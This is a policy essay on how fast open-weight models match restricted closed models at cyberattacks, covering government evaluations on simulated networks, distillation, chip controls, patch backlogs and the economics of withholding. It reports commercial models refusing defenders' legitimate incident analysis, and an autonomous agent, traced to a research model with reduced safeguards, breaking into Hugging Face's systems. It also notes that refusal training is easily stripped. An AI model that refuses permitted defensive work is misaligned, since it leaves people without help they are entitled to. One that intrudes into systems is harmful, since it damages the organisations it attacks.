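On The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models had done so six and seven times. UK AISI and CAISI had switched off the American models' filters to measure their full capabilities. They used only a small set of tests and described the results as preliminary, but the security company Irregular found a similar pattern in its own tests. Kimi K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2 at long attacks, but it had no confirmed success on Irregular's harder set of problems.

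Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and promised to release the weights by 4 November. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the stage that teaches a model that can already predict text to carry out tasks. AISI then compared it with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June, on three new simulated networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that it is the first open model to perform comparably to Mythos 5. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) gives the detailed results.

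| Simulated network | Defences | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | Basic protection, including antivirus software; the attacker starts inside | Completed 3 of 10 attempts | Completed 2 of 10 attempts |
| Doing Life Advanced | Updated machines with fewer user privileges; the attacker starts outside | Completed 1 of 10 attempts | Completed none, reached step 21 of 23 at best |
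| Zero Energy | Strong protection and no planted route to break in | Completed none of 12 attempts | Completed none of 12 attempts |

The two models could still differ a good deal. Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%. A model that could break into Zero Energy one time in five would fail all 12 attempts in about 7% of such tests. As in July, the networks had no active defenders, and AISI did not test the models on exploit development, where Kimi K3 had been weakest.

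After the December test, it is hard to argue that the closed models' leap in the spring put them permanently out of reach. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro about four and a half months after Mythos 5, a lag within the range AISI had measured in July, although the open models now had much more to catch up with. Extra post-training seems to have closed much of the gap in about three months, without a new base model. AISI expects that during 2027 open-weight models will match the closed models of December 2026.

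A model's general ability is a poor guide to which capabilities remain exclusive. Moonshot reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of realistic programming tasks, compared with 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. But GPT-6 Astra broke into Zero Energy in every completed run, and Kimi K3.1 Pro never did.

### Why a state's delay can be shorter or longer

The open-weight lag is measured between public releases, but a state can have a capability without releasing anything. Suppose a company finishes a closed model in January and releases it in June. A state agency secretly finishes an equally good model in April, and an open-weight equal appears in November. The measured lag is five months, but the agency was only three months behind the company and had an equally good model before the public did. The example is plausible, since DeepMind had a model better than GPT-3 for a year before announcing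 it.

An agency that stole the weights of a closed model would have the capability immediately, and the lag would not change. It might also get early access from a company in its own country. Moonshot had Kimi K3.1 Pro before offering it to customers in October, and those customers could use it before anyone could download the weights.

Withholding a model can also delay a state for longer than the lag in test results, because an open-weight model that matches it on a test may not match it in an operation. A spy agency usually wants to stay unnoticed in a well-guarded network for months. AISI's networks don't test this, since nobody is monitoring them and there is no penalty for a noisy attack. An agency would also have to build the model into its own tools and learn when to trust it.

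However, states already employ skilled hackers who can supply what a model lacks, and they may not need the best model. In Epoch's controlled test, GLM-5.3 studied Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. It worked out the flaws behind them and built working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. The model was six to seven months behind by Epoch's measure, but it was an adequate substitute for that task. Commey's method of dating the end of a delay therefore gives an earlier date than the open-weight lag implies for some attacks and a later one for others.

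The lag applies better to opportunistic actors, because they depend on what others release. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks, so an opportunist could have used it through Moonshot's service before the weights came out, though the company might have noticed. A successful run cost about $42 in fees. If failed attempts cost the same, an attack that succeeds one time in ten would cost about $420 per success on average.

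### DeepSeek-R1 and distillation

One developer's open release can give many others a capability that another company has withheld. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. The company kept the weights and training method secret and showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning. About four months later, in January 2025, DeepSeek published the weights of a comparable model, R1. A newsletter listed by Epoch describes R1 as a rival to o1 at a thirtieth of the cost.

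DeepSeek also published its method, which largely consisted of rewarding a model for correct answers to problems in fields such as mathematics, where a computer can check the result. Any laboratory with a good base model could then try the same thing. DeepSeek also trained much smaller models on R1's answers and released them. The smallest can run on a laptop. Together, the weights, the method and the small models helped all three of the actors Shevlane and Dafoe imagined, from the state agency to the person at home.

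DeepSeek made these smaller models by distilling its own larger one. The same process can copy a rival's model, so access to the rival's service can replace part of the research. Soon after R1 appeared, OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's researchers later told reviewers for the journal *Nature* that R1 had not learned from examples of reasoning written by OpenAI's models. They accepted that the web pages used to train R1's base model could have included text from other AI systems.

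According to The Decoder, the American science adviser Michael Kratsios made a similar accusation about Kimi K3, saying that Moonshot had trained it on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Outsiders can't easily judge such claims, because two models can resemble each other whether one was trained on the other's outputs or both were trained on the same web pages.

If Moonshot did use Fable's outputs, that would help explain why Kimi K3 was strong in general but weak at writing exploits. Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced offensive work, so Fable's outputs would contain few examples to learn from. Filters would then protect a capability in two ways, by refusing attackers and by keeping the skill out of the outputs that rivals train on. But the same pattern would appear if Moonshot had put less effort into hacking skills. Kimi K3.1 Pro's results on the simulated networks suggest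 that a developer can fill much of the gap with its own training, so this protection may last only months.

### Chips and memory

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, where most of the leading open-weight developers are based. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, and that additions to this computing power double every nine months.

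On these figures the United States has about seven times as much as China, or nearly three doublings. If the lag in models depended only on the number of chips, and China followed the same growth path, its developers would be about two years behind. They are 4 to 7 months behind, so chips explain at most part of the difference between the countries' models. Chinese developers can learn from published methods, skip experiments that failed elsewhere, and rent chips in other countries. American chips are also divided among several competing companies and millions of users.

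The controls may still be working, since the lag might be even shorter without them, but nobody can measure that directly. They may also limit how many copies of a model Chinese companies can run more than they limit how capable the best model is. Enforcement is uncertain too. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the controls cover. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on them, the model is weak evidence of what a developer can do without such chips.

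The hardware needed to run a very large model delays weaker actors even after its release. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, gives the size of Kimi K3 as 2.8 trillion parameters, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same base. If each parameter takes half a byte, which is already heavy compression, the weights fill

2.8 × 10¹² × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes

of memory. That is 18 processors with 80 gigabytes each, before the model has done any work. A criminal group could rent them, but a person with a good home computer could not run the model at all.

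Smaller models shorten this second wait. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for a home graphics processor match the best closed models within a year. Someone who wants to run a model privately at home may therefore wait several months longer than a company with its own servers. The difference matters for misuse because nobody can watch a model on a private machine the way a hosting company can watch its customers.

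### Whether the developers form a community

Shared restraint could extend these delays if the leading developers acted like a small community with common values. There are few of them, and some restrict access in similar ways. OpenAI offers separate levels of access for defensive work and simulated attacks. Google gives vetted defenders a version of its Gemini 4 Argon model without the usual cyber guardrails, much as Anthropic does with its restricted models. None of these companies is known to have released the weights of its strongest hacking model.

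Developers of open-weight models have also delayed releases and limited capabilities. In August Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, while selected security partners worked with the model. Maier reports that Moonshot measured Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights. This should protect better than teaching the model to refuse, because users with the weights can often undo refusal training easily. They could still try to train the skill back in, but they would need suitable data and computing power.

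Moonshot's account is the only public evidence of how well this worked. AISI's December test can't confirm it because the test did not cover exploit development. Kimi K3.1 Pro could still break into two simulated networks in that test, so it remained capable of cyberattacks despite whatever Moonshot removed.

Safeguards vary widely among developers. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks but usually complied when asked again. GLM-5.2 helped with exploit development, though CAISI thought it might resist manipulation better than other Chinese models. In the joint study, Kimi K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack. TechInformed notes that Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights under a custom licence, which binds honest companies but is unlikely to deter criminals.

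The developers also disagree about what should spread. Anthropic and OpenAI think an expert hacking model should go only to people they have checked. Z.ai argued in August that an open world "must also have an open shield", and presented the release of GLM-5.3's weights as a service to defenders. This is a serious position, since many people who maintain important software will never be on an American company's list. But the disagreement means that the developers fail the main test of a values-aligned community, which is agreement on what to withhold. Z.ai's two weeks are also short compared with the 4 to 7 months that open-weight models usually take to catch up.

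Competition weakens the evidence from the closed developers as well. GPT-6 Cyber was OpenAI's fourth security model of 2026, and the company had just hired a chief revenue officer from the security industry. Shao cites a forecast that spending on AI security would reach $51.3 billion that year, almost double the 2025 figure. Restricting access to a powerful security model can prevent misuse and also help sell the model to large customers. The companies could therefore be acting alike because they have similar business interests, and they might stop if those interests change.

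Restraint by one company does little to slow the others. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next large model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days. The pause delays development rather than withholding a technology, because Anthropic has not yet trained the model. Nobody can check the forecast yet, but it is consistent with events earlier in 2026, when one company restricted a capability in April and a competitor made it available within weeks.

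## When the time gained is worth its cost

In 2026, a developer that restricted its best hacking model could expect an open-weight rival to match it within about half a year. The delay helps if defenders use it to fix the flaws the model could exploit, but many of them are also waiting for access to the model. Commey analyzed this trade-off mathematically.

### Whom a restriction delays

In the model, a developer restricts a finished AI system, and two groups look for substitutes. Well-resourced adversaries find one at a rate of λS per year and ordinary defenders at a rate of λD. Both rates are constant, so a group with rate λ waits an average of 1/λ years. If an actor has several independent routes to a substitute, its rate is the sum of the rates for those routes.

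Suppose a spy agency would need two years on average to build its own system, four to steal one, and five to distil one. The yearly rates of the three routes add up to 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.95, so the average wait is about 1.05 years, even though the fastest route alone takes two years on average. Perfect protection against theft would lower the total rate to 0.70 and lengthen the wait to 1.43 years. These totals match Commey's baseline values, λS = 0.95 and λD = 0.70, but the division into routes is invented.

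To compare the groups, Commey adds up the time each can expect to have the capability and gives later years less weight, using a discount rate ρ. An actor who obtains a substitute at time T and keeps it has access worth e^(−ρT)/ρ. Averaged over all possible values of T, this comes to

A = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

A rises with λ, so restriction gives adversaries more access than defenders exactly when λS is greater than λD. With ρ at its baseline of 0.35, immediate release would give each group 2.86 discounted years of access. Under restriction, adversaries get 2.09 and defenders get 1.90, so defenders lose more.

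The result follows almost directly from the assumptions and does not show that release is better. It leaves out opportunistic actors, who cannot build, steal or distil anything and so have a rate λ close to zero. The chance that an actor still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt), which is also how much immediate release would add to that actor's chance of having the capability by then.

| Actor | Rate per year | Still without a substitute after one year | After three years |
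|---|---|---|---|
| Well-resourced adversary | 0.95 | 39% | 6% |
| Ordinary defender | 0.70 | 50% | 12% |
| Opportunistic actor | About 0 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

Restriction therefore stops opportunists only until someone publishes an open-weight equivalent, which supplies all three groups at once. The waits in Commey's model are independent, which rules out a single event ending them all, but open releases ended several delays in 2026.

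Nobody has measured either rate, and defenders may be the faster group. In one of Commey's examples, the adversary's rate (λS) is 0.2 and the defender's (λD) is 1.5, and release adds 3.7 times as much to the adversary's chances after a year as to the defender's. A hostile state, however, may already have a substitute. Restricting the model then doesn't hinder that state, and is worthwhile only if it prevents enough misuse and lasting harm elsewhere to outweigh what defenders lose.

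### Giving defenders a head start

A defender-first window is a period in which selected defenders have a capability before the public does. It succeeds if they put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy protection at a rate of μ per year and the window lasts τ years, the chance of success is

μ/(μ + λS) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λS)τ))

The fraction is the chance that defenders finish before adversaries, given unlimited time. The bracket is the chance that either of them finishes before the window closes.

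Commey works out a discouraging case in which protection takes two years on average and adversaries need only three months. A one-year window then succeeds 11% of the time, and an unlimited window would do hardly any better, because adversaries usually finish first. With his baseline values, a one-year window succeeds about 70% of the time. The other rows of the table apply his formula to different values.

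| Deployment rate, μ | Adversaries' rate, λS | Window | Chance that protection comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 1 year | 11% |
| 2.5 | 0.95 | 1 year | 70% |
| 2.5 | 0.95 | 6 months | 60% |
| 5 | 0.95 | 1 year | 84% |
| 2.5 | 2 | 6 months | 50% |

Doubling the speed of deployment raises the 70% to 84%, while an endless window raises it only to 72%. The last row is closest to the open-weight lags that testers measured in 2026, assuming adversaries wait six months on average.

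The formula describes a single typical deployment. It leaves out patches that do not work, partners who leak the model, and defenders who never receive it. A hospital without access to the model is no safer because a bank with access has repaired its own systems.

### Which policy wins

Commey compares four policies by their total benefits minus harms. Under controlled access, the developer keeps the weights indefinitely. Under a defender-first window, the developer releases them publicly when the window ends, with safeguards such as training the model to refuse harmful requests. Under the other two policies, the developer publishes the weights immediately, either with safeguards or with almost none. Commey calculated the best policy for 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, then repeated the calculation with narrower and wider input ranges.

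| Policy | Share of settings in which it is best | Share with wider ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate release with safeguards | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first window | 31.3% | About 24% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Immediate release with minimal restrictions | 6.8% | 10.6% |

Commey chose these illustrative inputs to show how the effects compete and did not estimate them from data, so 43.6% is not the probability that release with safeguards is right. Controlled access is best in only 7.7% of settings with the narrow ranges, but choosing different limits alone can raise that share to 32%.

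The direction of the effects is more informative than the shares. Controlled access does best in 2.5% of settings in the quarter with the least opportunistic misuse and 38.2% in the quarter with the most. Adversaries' speed matters less. The share falls from 25.3% in the quarter where they are slowest to 12.9% in the quarter where they are fastest. The case for long restriction therefore depends more on how many opportunists there are, and how much harm they would do, than on how soon a rival state catches up.

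The success of release with safeguards depends partly on the baseline assumption that safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse, even though well-resourced users can remove them. This assumption may be too generous, because one skilled user can remove the safeguards and publish the altered model for opportunists to download. If that happens routinely, the safeguards deter much less, and the defender-first window and controlled access look better.

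### Falling costs

Commey's rates are constant, but copying an AI capability gets cheaper every year. For example, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) report in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that training a program to label photographs with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Part of the fall came from better chips, as the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years. More of it came from better algorithms, which halved the computation needed about every nine months.

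Together these two trends halve the cost about every six and a half months. At that pace, a capability that costs $100 million to create would cost $1 million after about three and a half years. The figures come from image recognition, and costs may fall at a different rate for language models, but GPT-3 also became several times cheaper to copy within two years.

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of this trend. The access effect is that more people can afford a given capability. The performance effect is that the biggest spenders also get more for their money, so they usually keep their lead and encounter new dangers first. They can then use their stronger models to protect others from weaker ones, for example by finding software flaws before attackers do.

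A lead does not always provide a defence. A model that is excellent at predicting proteins may not find a cure for a poison that a somewhat weaker model designed. A dangerous capability can also appear first in a small, specialised model, in which case the largest companies might have no warning to give. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needed about a thousandth of the computation that GPT-3 did.

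### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that a government can always monitor the most advanced AI by looking for the largest computing clusters. Keeping terrorists from a particular capability, such as help with making smallpox, is harder because that capability gets cheaper to develop every year. If the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, she writes, inspectors would eventually have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of it, and control would become more intrusive and less effective.

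Withholding a fixed capability therefore works only for a limited time. Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability, when society knows what is coming and can prepare. She offers only a sketch of how to prepare, and most of her suggestions do not require AI. They include training the operators of power and water systems, screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, and planning how to recover from a large cyberattack.

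She sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can keep new models private for months or years, which she supports. They can also forecast dangerous capabilities earlier, for instance by testing how much a model helps novices with laboratory work. Forecasting a capability six months earlier gains as much time to prepare as keeping a model private for six more months, and it doesn't exclude anyone from the technology.

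*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) separates measures that change what AI can do or who gets it from measures that reduce the harm AI does once it has spread. Bernardi and colleagues want both, but think work on the most advanced systems has concentrated on restricting capabilities, which becomes less feasible as costs fall.

Governments could try to slow the fall in costs by restricting AI research. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, explains why this would be hard to police. About half of the algorithmic improvements behind two leading models needed fewer than eight advanced processors, or the equivalent, to develop. He knows of no method that could reliably find every group of computers that small. Testing whether an idea works at full scale takes far more equipment, so inspectors would be more likely to notice those tests.

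Toner acknowledges that adaptation may fail. The buffer may be too short, several threats may arrive together, or a new technique may suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking. Her argument covers only misuse by people, and she is less hopeful about adapting to AI systems that escape human control.

### The case for non-proliferation

Toner was responding to Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) for keeping the most dangerous AI capabilities from terrorists and small hostile states altogether. They accept that technologies that favour defence should spread widely, and would restrict only those that favour attack and could cause a catastrophe.

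They put biological weapons and attacks on essential infrastructure in that class. An engineered virus spreads by itself, while a vaccine takes time to develop and many viruses still have no cure. Power stations and waterworks often run software that has gone unpatched for years, sometimes because the machines cannot be stopped or the company that wrote it no longer exists. An attacker needs only one overlooked flaw. Programs that update often, such as Chrome, are much easier to defend.

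In the formula for a defender-first window, this claim means that μ is very low. If protecting a water system takes ten years, a window of six months or even two years achieves little. Hendrycks and colleagues infer that the restriction has to last, while Toner infers that the work has to start now, since no restriction will last ten years. Each could be right about the weakness in the other's position, because the restriction may end early and work that starts now may not be finished by then.

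Hendrycks and colleagues propose that governments track advanced AI chips much as they track enriched uranium, with licences, inspections and chips that stop working outside approved countries. Developers would guard their model weights and screen users. Hendrycks and colleagues consider it implausible to keep secrets from a superpower, and warn that trying would drive away the foreign researchers on whom American companies depend. They aim only to stop groups that cannot build the technology themselves, and withholding has worked best against such groups.

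Chip controls are poorly suited to stopping a capability's spread once it needs little computing power. Toner thinks they could limit who builds the largest clusters but could not stop somebody from stacking eight processors in a basement. The plan from Hendrycks and colleagues also requires every developer with a dangerous model, including those in China, to keep its weights private. They hope that China would agree out of self-interest, as the Soviet Union and the United States did on some nuclear questions. By the end of 2026, open-weight releases had made much of this plan obsolete for hacking. It has a better chance in biology, where an attacker still needs materials and laboratory skill as well as a model.

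### Flaws reported and flaws fixed

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview, allows a rare check on whether defenders use the time gained. Anthropic keeps a public record of the flaws its models find in open-source software. Coopersmith (2026) copied the record's first totals to a security mailing list in May, in a post titled *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The newest totals from Anthropic (2026) date from November.

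| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to projects | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share with a patch | 6% | 12% |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between these dates, Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week, and maintainers, the programmers who look after the projects, fixed about 23. At that pace, they would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even if no new reports arrived.

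The ledger also gives a rough estimate of μ. On average, about 3,000 reported flaws were waiting, and maintainers fixed 532 in 164 days, or about 0.4 fixes per waiting flaw per year. Using 0.4 instead of Commey's baseline of 2.5, while keeping his baseline rate for adversaries, lowers the chance that protection comes first within a year from 70% to 22%.

That estimate has errors in both directions. Some reports are duplicates or describe harmless bugs that nobody will fix, so 0.4 understates how quickly maintainers deal with the serious flaws. But Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when the maintainers release a fix, and users may take months to install it.

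There are too few people to review and patch the flaws that AI models find. Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws by November, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376, of which they confirmed 94%. Anthropic calls this human review the rate-limiting step. Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* reports that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. At that rate, a volunteer with forty reports would have more than a year of work.

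VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is more critical of the same ledger. The company, which sells information about software flaws, counted only 217 entries marked as fixed, 15 more than in September. Over the same two months, the number marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670. Some of these are flaws that other people found while the reports waited, as one would expect when many researchers use similar tools. Maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports because they did not describe security flaws.

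Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked this criticism against Anthropic's figures and found it only partly correct. The figure of 217 covers individual entries marked as fixed, while Anthropic's total of 629 includes every patch the company knows of. The ledger also omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products.

Those private repairs could be the larger part of the project. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports Anthropic's figure of at least 129,000 verified flaws found through Glasswing between April and July, based on a survey of some of the partners. The figure doesn't measure how many were fixed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that it fixed that many in its own systems. Large companies with paid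 security staff therefore seem to have used the time well. Volunteers seem to have used it much less well, although their code runs inside many of the companies' products.

The harm the repairs prevented is harder to estimate. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 published flaws that Anthropic was credited with finding, and treats this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But the number could also be low because maintainers fixed the most dangerous flaws in time.

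### Disclosure deadlines as a model

Security researchers have long withheld the details of a newly found flaw for an agreed period, often 90 days. They tell the developer in private at the start and publish the details at the end, whether or not a fix is ready. The wait gives the developer time to write a patch, and the deadline gives it a reason to hurry. A longer wait allows more repairs but also gives criminals more time to find the flaw themselves. Commey notes that Arora, Telang and Xu derived the best waiting time from this trade-off in a 2008 analysis, and that a defender-first window has the same structure.

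As AI makes rediscovery faster, the best waiting time should get shorter. Anthropic plans a 30-day deadline for serious flaws from January 2027, according to EconoTimes. If maintainers need two weeks on average and their times vary as in Commey's model, they would meet that deadline for 88% of flaws. At the patching rate implied by the ledger, they would meet it for about 3%. A shorter deadline helps users of well-staffed software but exposes users of neglected software, unless somebody pays for the extra work.

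For each unpublished flaw, Anthropic's ledger also lists a hash, a short code computed from the flaw's details. The hash doesn't reveal the flaw, but outsiders can later compare it with the published report to confirm that Anthropic had the finding by the date it listed the hash.

It is harder to set a deadline for releasing an AI model than for disclosing a software flaw. The finder of a flaw knows which developer has to act, whereas a model may reveal weaknesses in thousands of products. Commey would therefore base the end of the withholding period on results, such as tested patches and the number of important projects covered, instead of a date. That makes sense for safety, but it removes the main advantage of a deadline, that whoever withholds the model can't keep extending it. The model's developer could combine the two by promising a latest release date and releasing earlier if the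 repairs go well.

### Defenders shut out

In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into some of the systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Its staff had to examine more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. Commey, citing the company's own reports, writes that the staff first tried leading commercial models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff then finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they ran on their own machines. This also kept sensitive evidence, including stolen passwords and keys, away from outside companies.

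*When Guardrails Go Wrong*, a column from the education company DeepLearning.AI, presents the episode as a reversal of the usual story, with a closed model causing the attack and an open one helping to stop it. OpenAI's investigation did find that the main cause was one of its internal research models, which was running with reduced safeguards during a test. But Commey cautions that the case does not show that ordinary access to commercial models caused the intrusion, or that publishing more weights would have prevented it. Nobody has compared the models under the same conditions or measured how often such refusals happen.

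The incident still shows the harm done by filters that cannot distinguish defenders from attackers. They delay defenders during an emergency but don't slow attackers who use an open-weight model.

Developers can respond by checking who the users are. Since October, Anthropic has offered vetted security teams three levels of access. The Hacker News reports that when Claude Opus 5.5 was tested on 50 security tasks, its safeguards blocked every task at the first request for users without approval. They blocked 46 tasks for users approved for defensive work and none for users approved to test systems by attacking them. For that last group, the model completed 34 tasks, as many as it did with no safeguards. The 46 blocked tasks suggest that a team approved only for defence could still be refused if its work looks like an attack, as Hugging Face's did.

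Vetting also takes time and favours well-known organisations. Saxe argues in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity* that restrictions hold back start-ups and independent researchers who would otherwise invent new tools for defenders. Hugging Face still recommended keeping the safeguards on hosted models and having a vetted open-weight model ready for work that those models refuse. Commey also suggests an emergency mode, in which identified responders get wider access for one case and the provider reviews the logs afterwards.

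### Power and profit

Withholding a capability leaves it under the control of whoever withholds it. A company that controls access can see what its users ask, refuse some of them, raise the price or withdraw the service. A government can put pressure on the company, and one break-in can affect every customer. Commey's baseline sets the expected loss from such events at zero. As that loss rises across the range he tested, the share of settings in which controlled access is best falls from 25.8% to 12.7%. A comparison that counts the dangers of release but not those of central control is therefore biased toward withholding.

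Restriction also earns money. In Commey's account, a laboratory weighs its profit against only the harm it bears itself. Controlled access protects its subscriptions, data and customers' dependence, whether or not the delay makes anyone safer. Schneier (2026), a well-known security expert, calls the restricted release "a fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*. He denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, and objects that Anthropic asks for trust while keeping the details to itself.

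A danger can be real even if the company warning of it has a commercial motive, and companies that favour openness have motives too. An open model can weaken a competitor's product or make the publisher's own design the standard, while other people are harmed by misuse. Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, points out that Nvidia, which has published a manifesto for open models, gains when many customers train models and none is large enough to design its own chips. He still thinks there are good arguments for openness, including that it can reduce the concentration of power.

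Outsiders can judge a restriction better by the developer's commitments than by guessing at its motives. Commey suggests that a developer state which groups the restriction delays, how each could get a substitute, what protection will be ready and when, and what events would reopen the decision. A company that restricts access mainly to preserve its sales would find it hard to say what protection will be ready and when.

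### Lambert's second thoughts

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who has long defended open models, has never opposed all delay. His essay *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* calls it a "total blessing" that open models trail closed ones by 6 to 18 months. In the autumn of 2026, he wrote that the world would have been more or less fine if the weights of Mythos had become public in April. He expected that existing trends would have sped up, with more attacks but no new kind of disaster. He pointed out that GLM-5.3 had since reached a similar level, and that little seemed to have changed more than a month after its release.

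A wave of serious flaws in widely used software, which people called "Black October", then emerged, along with a suspected theft of billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely keeps his view but admits he is nervous about it. He now thinks "fine" understates the expense and disruption of a forced change in how the industry maintains software, and he gives more credit to safety researchers who had predicted instability but not collapse.

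Part of his argument still holds after the October events. Most of the news was about finding flaws, and an attacker who finds one still has more to do. For example, the Firefox attack that Epoch AI built with GLM-5.3 works only if the victim visits a website the attacker has prepared. Lambert does not show that open-weight models caused the October events, and other people were using closed models to look for flaws at the same time.

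The quiet weeks after GLM-5.3's release are weaker evidence about April than he suggests. The model's weights appeared more than four months after Anthropic gave Mythos to its partners, so attackers in September faced software that the partners had been repairing since the spring. By November, maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the open-source flaws in Anthropic's ledger, too few to explain the calm. If the delay did prevent serious attacks, it was mostly because large companies fixed their own products. They have not published how many flaws they fixed, so the public cannot tell how much the repairs mattered.
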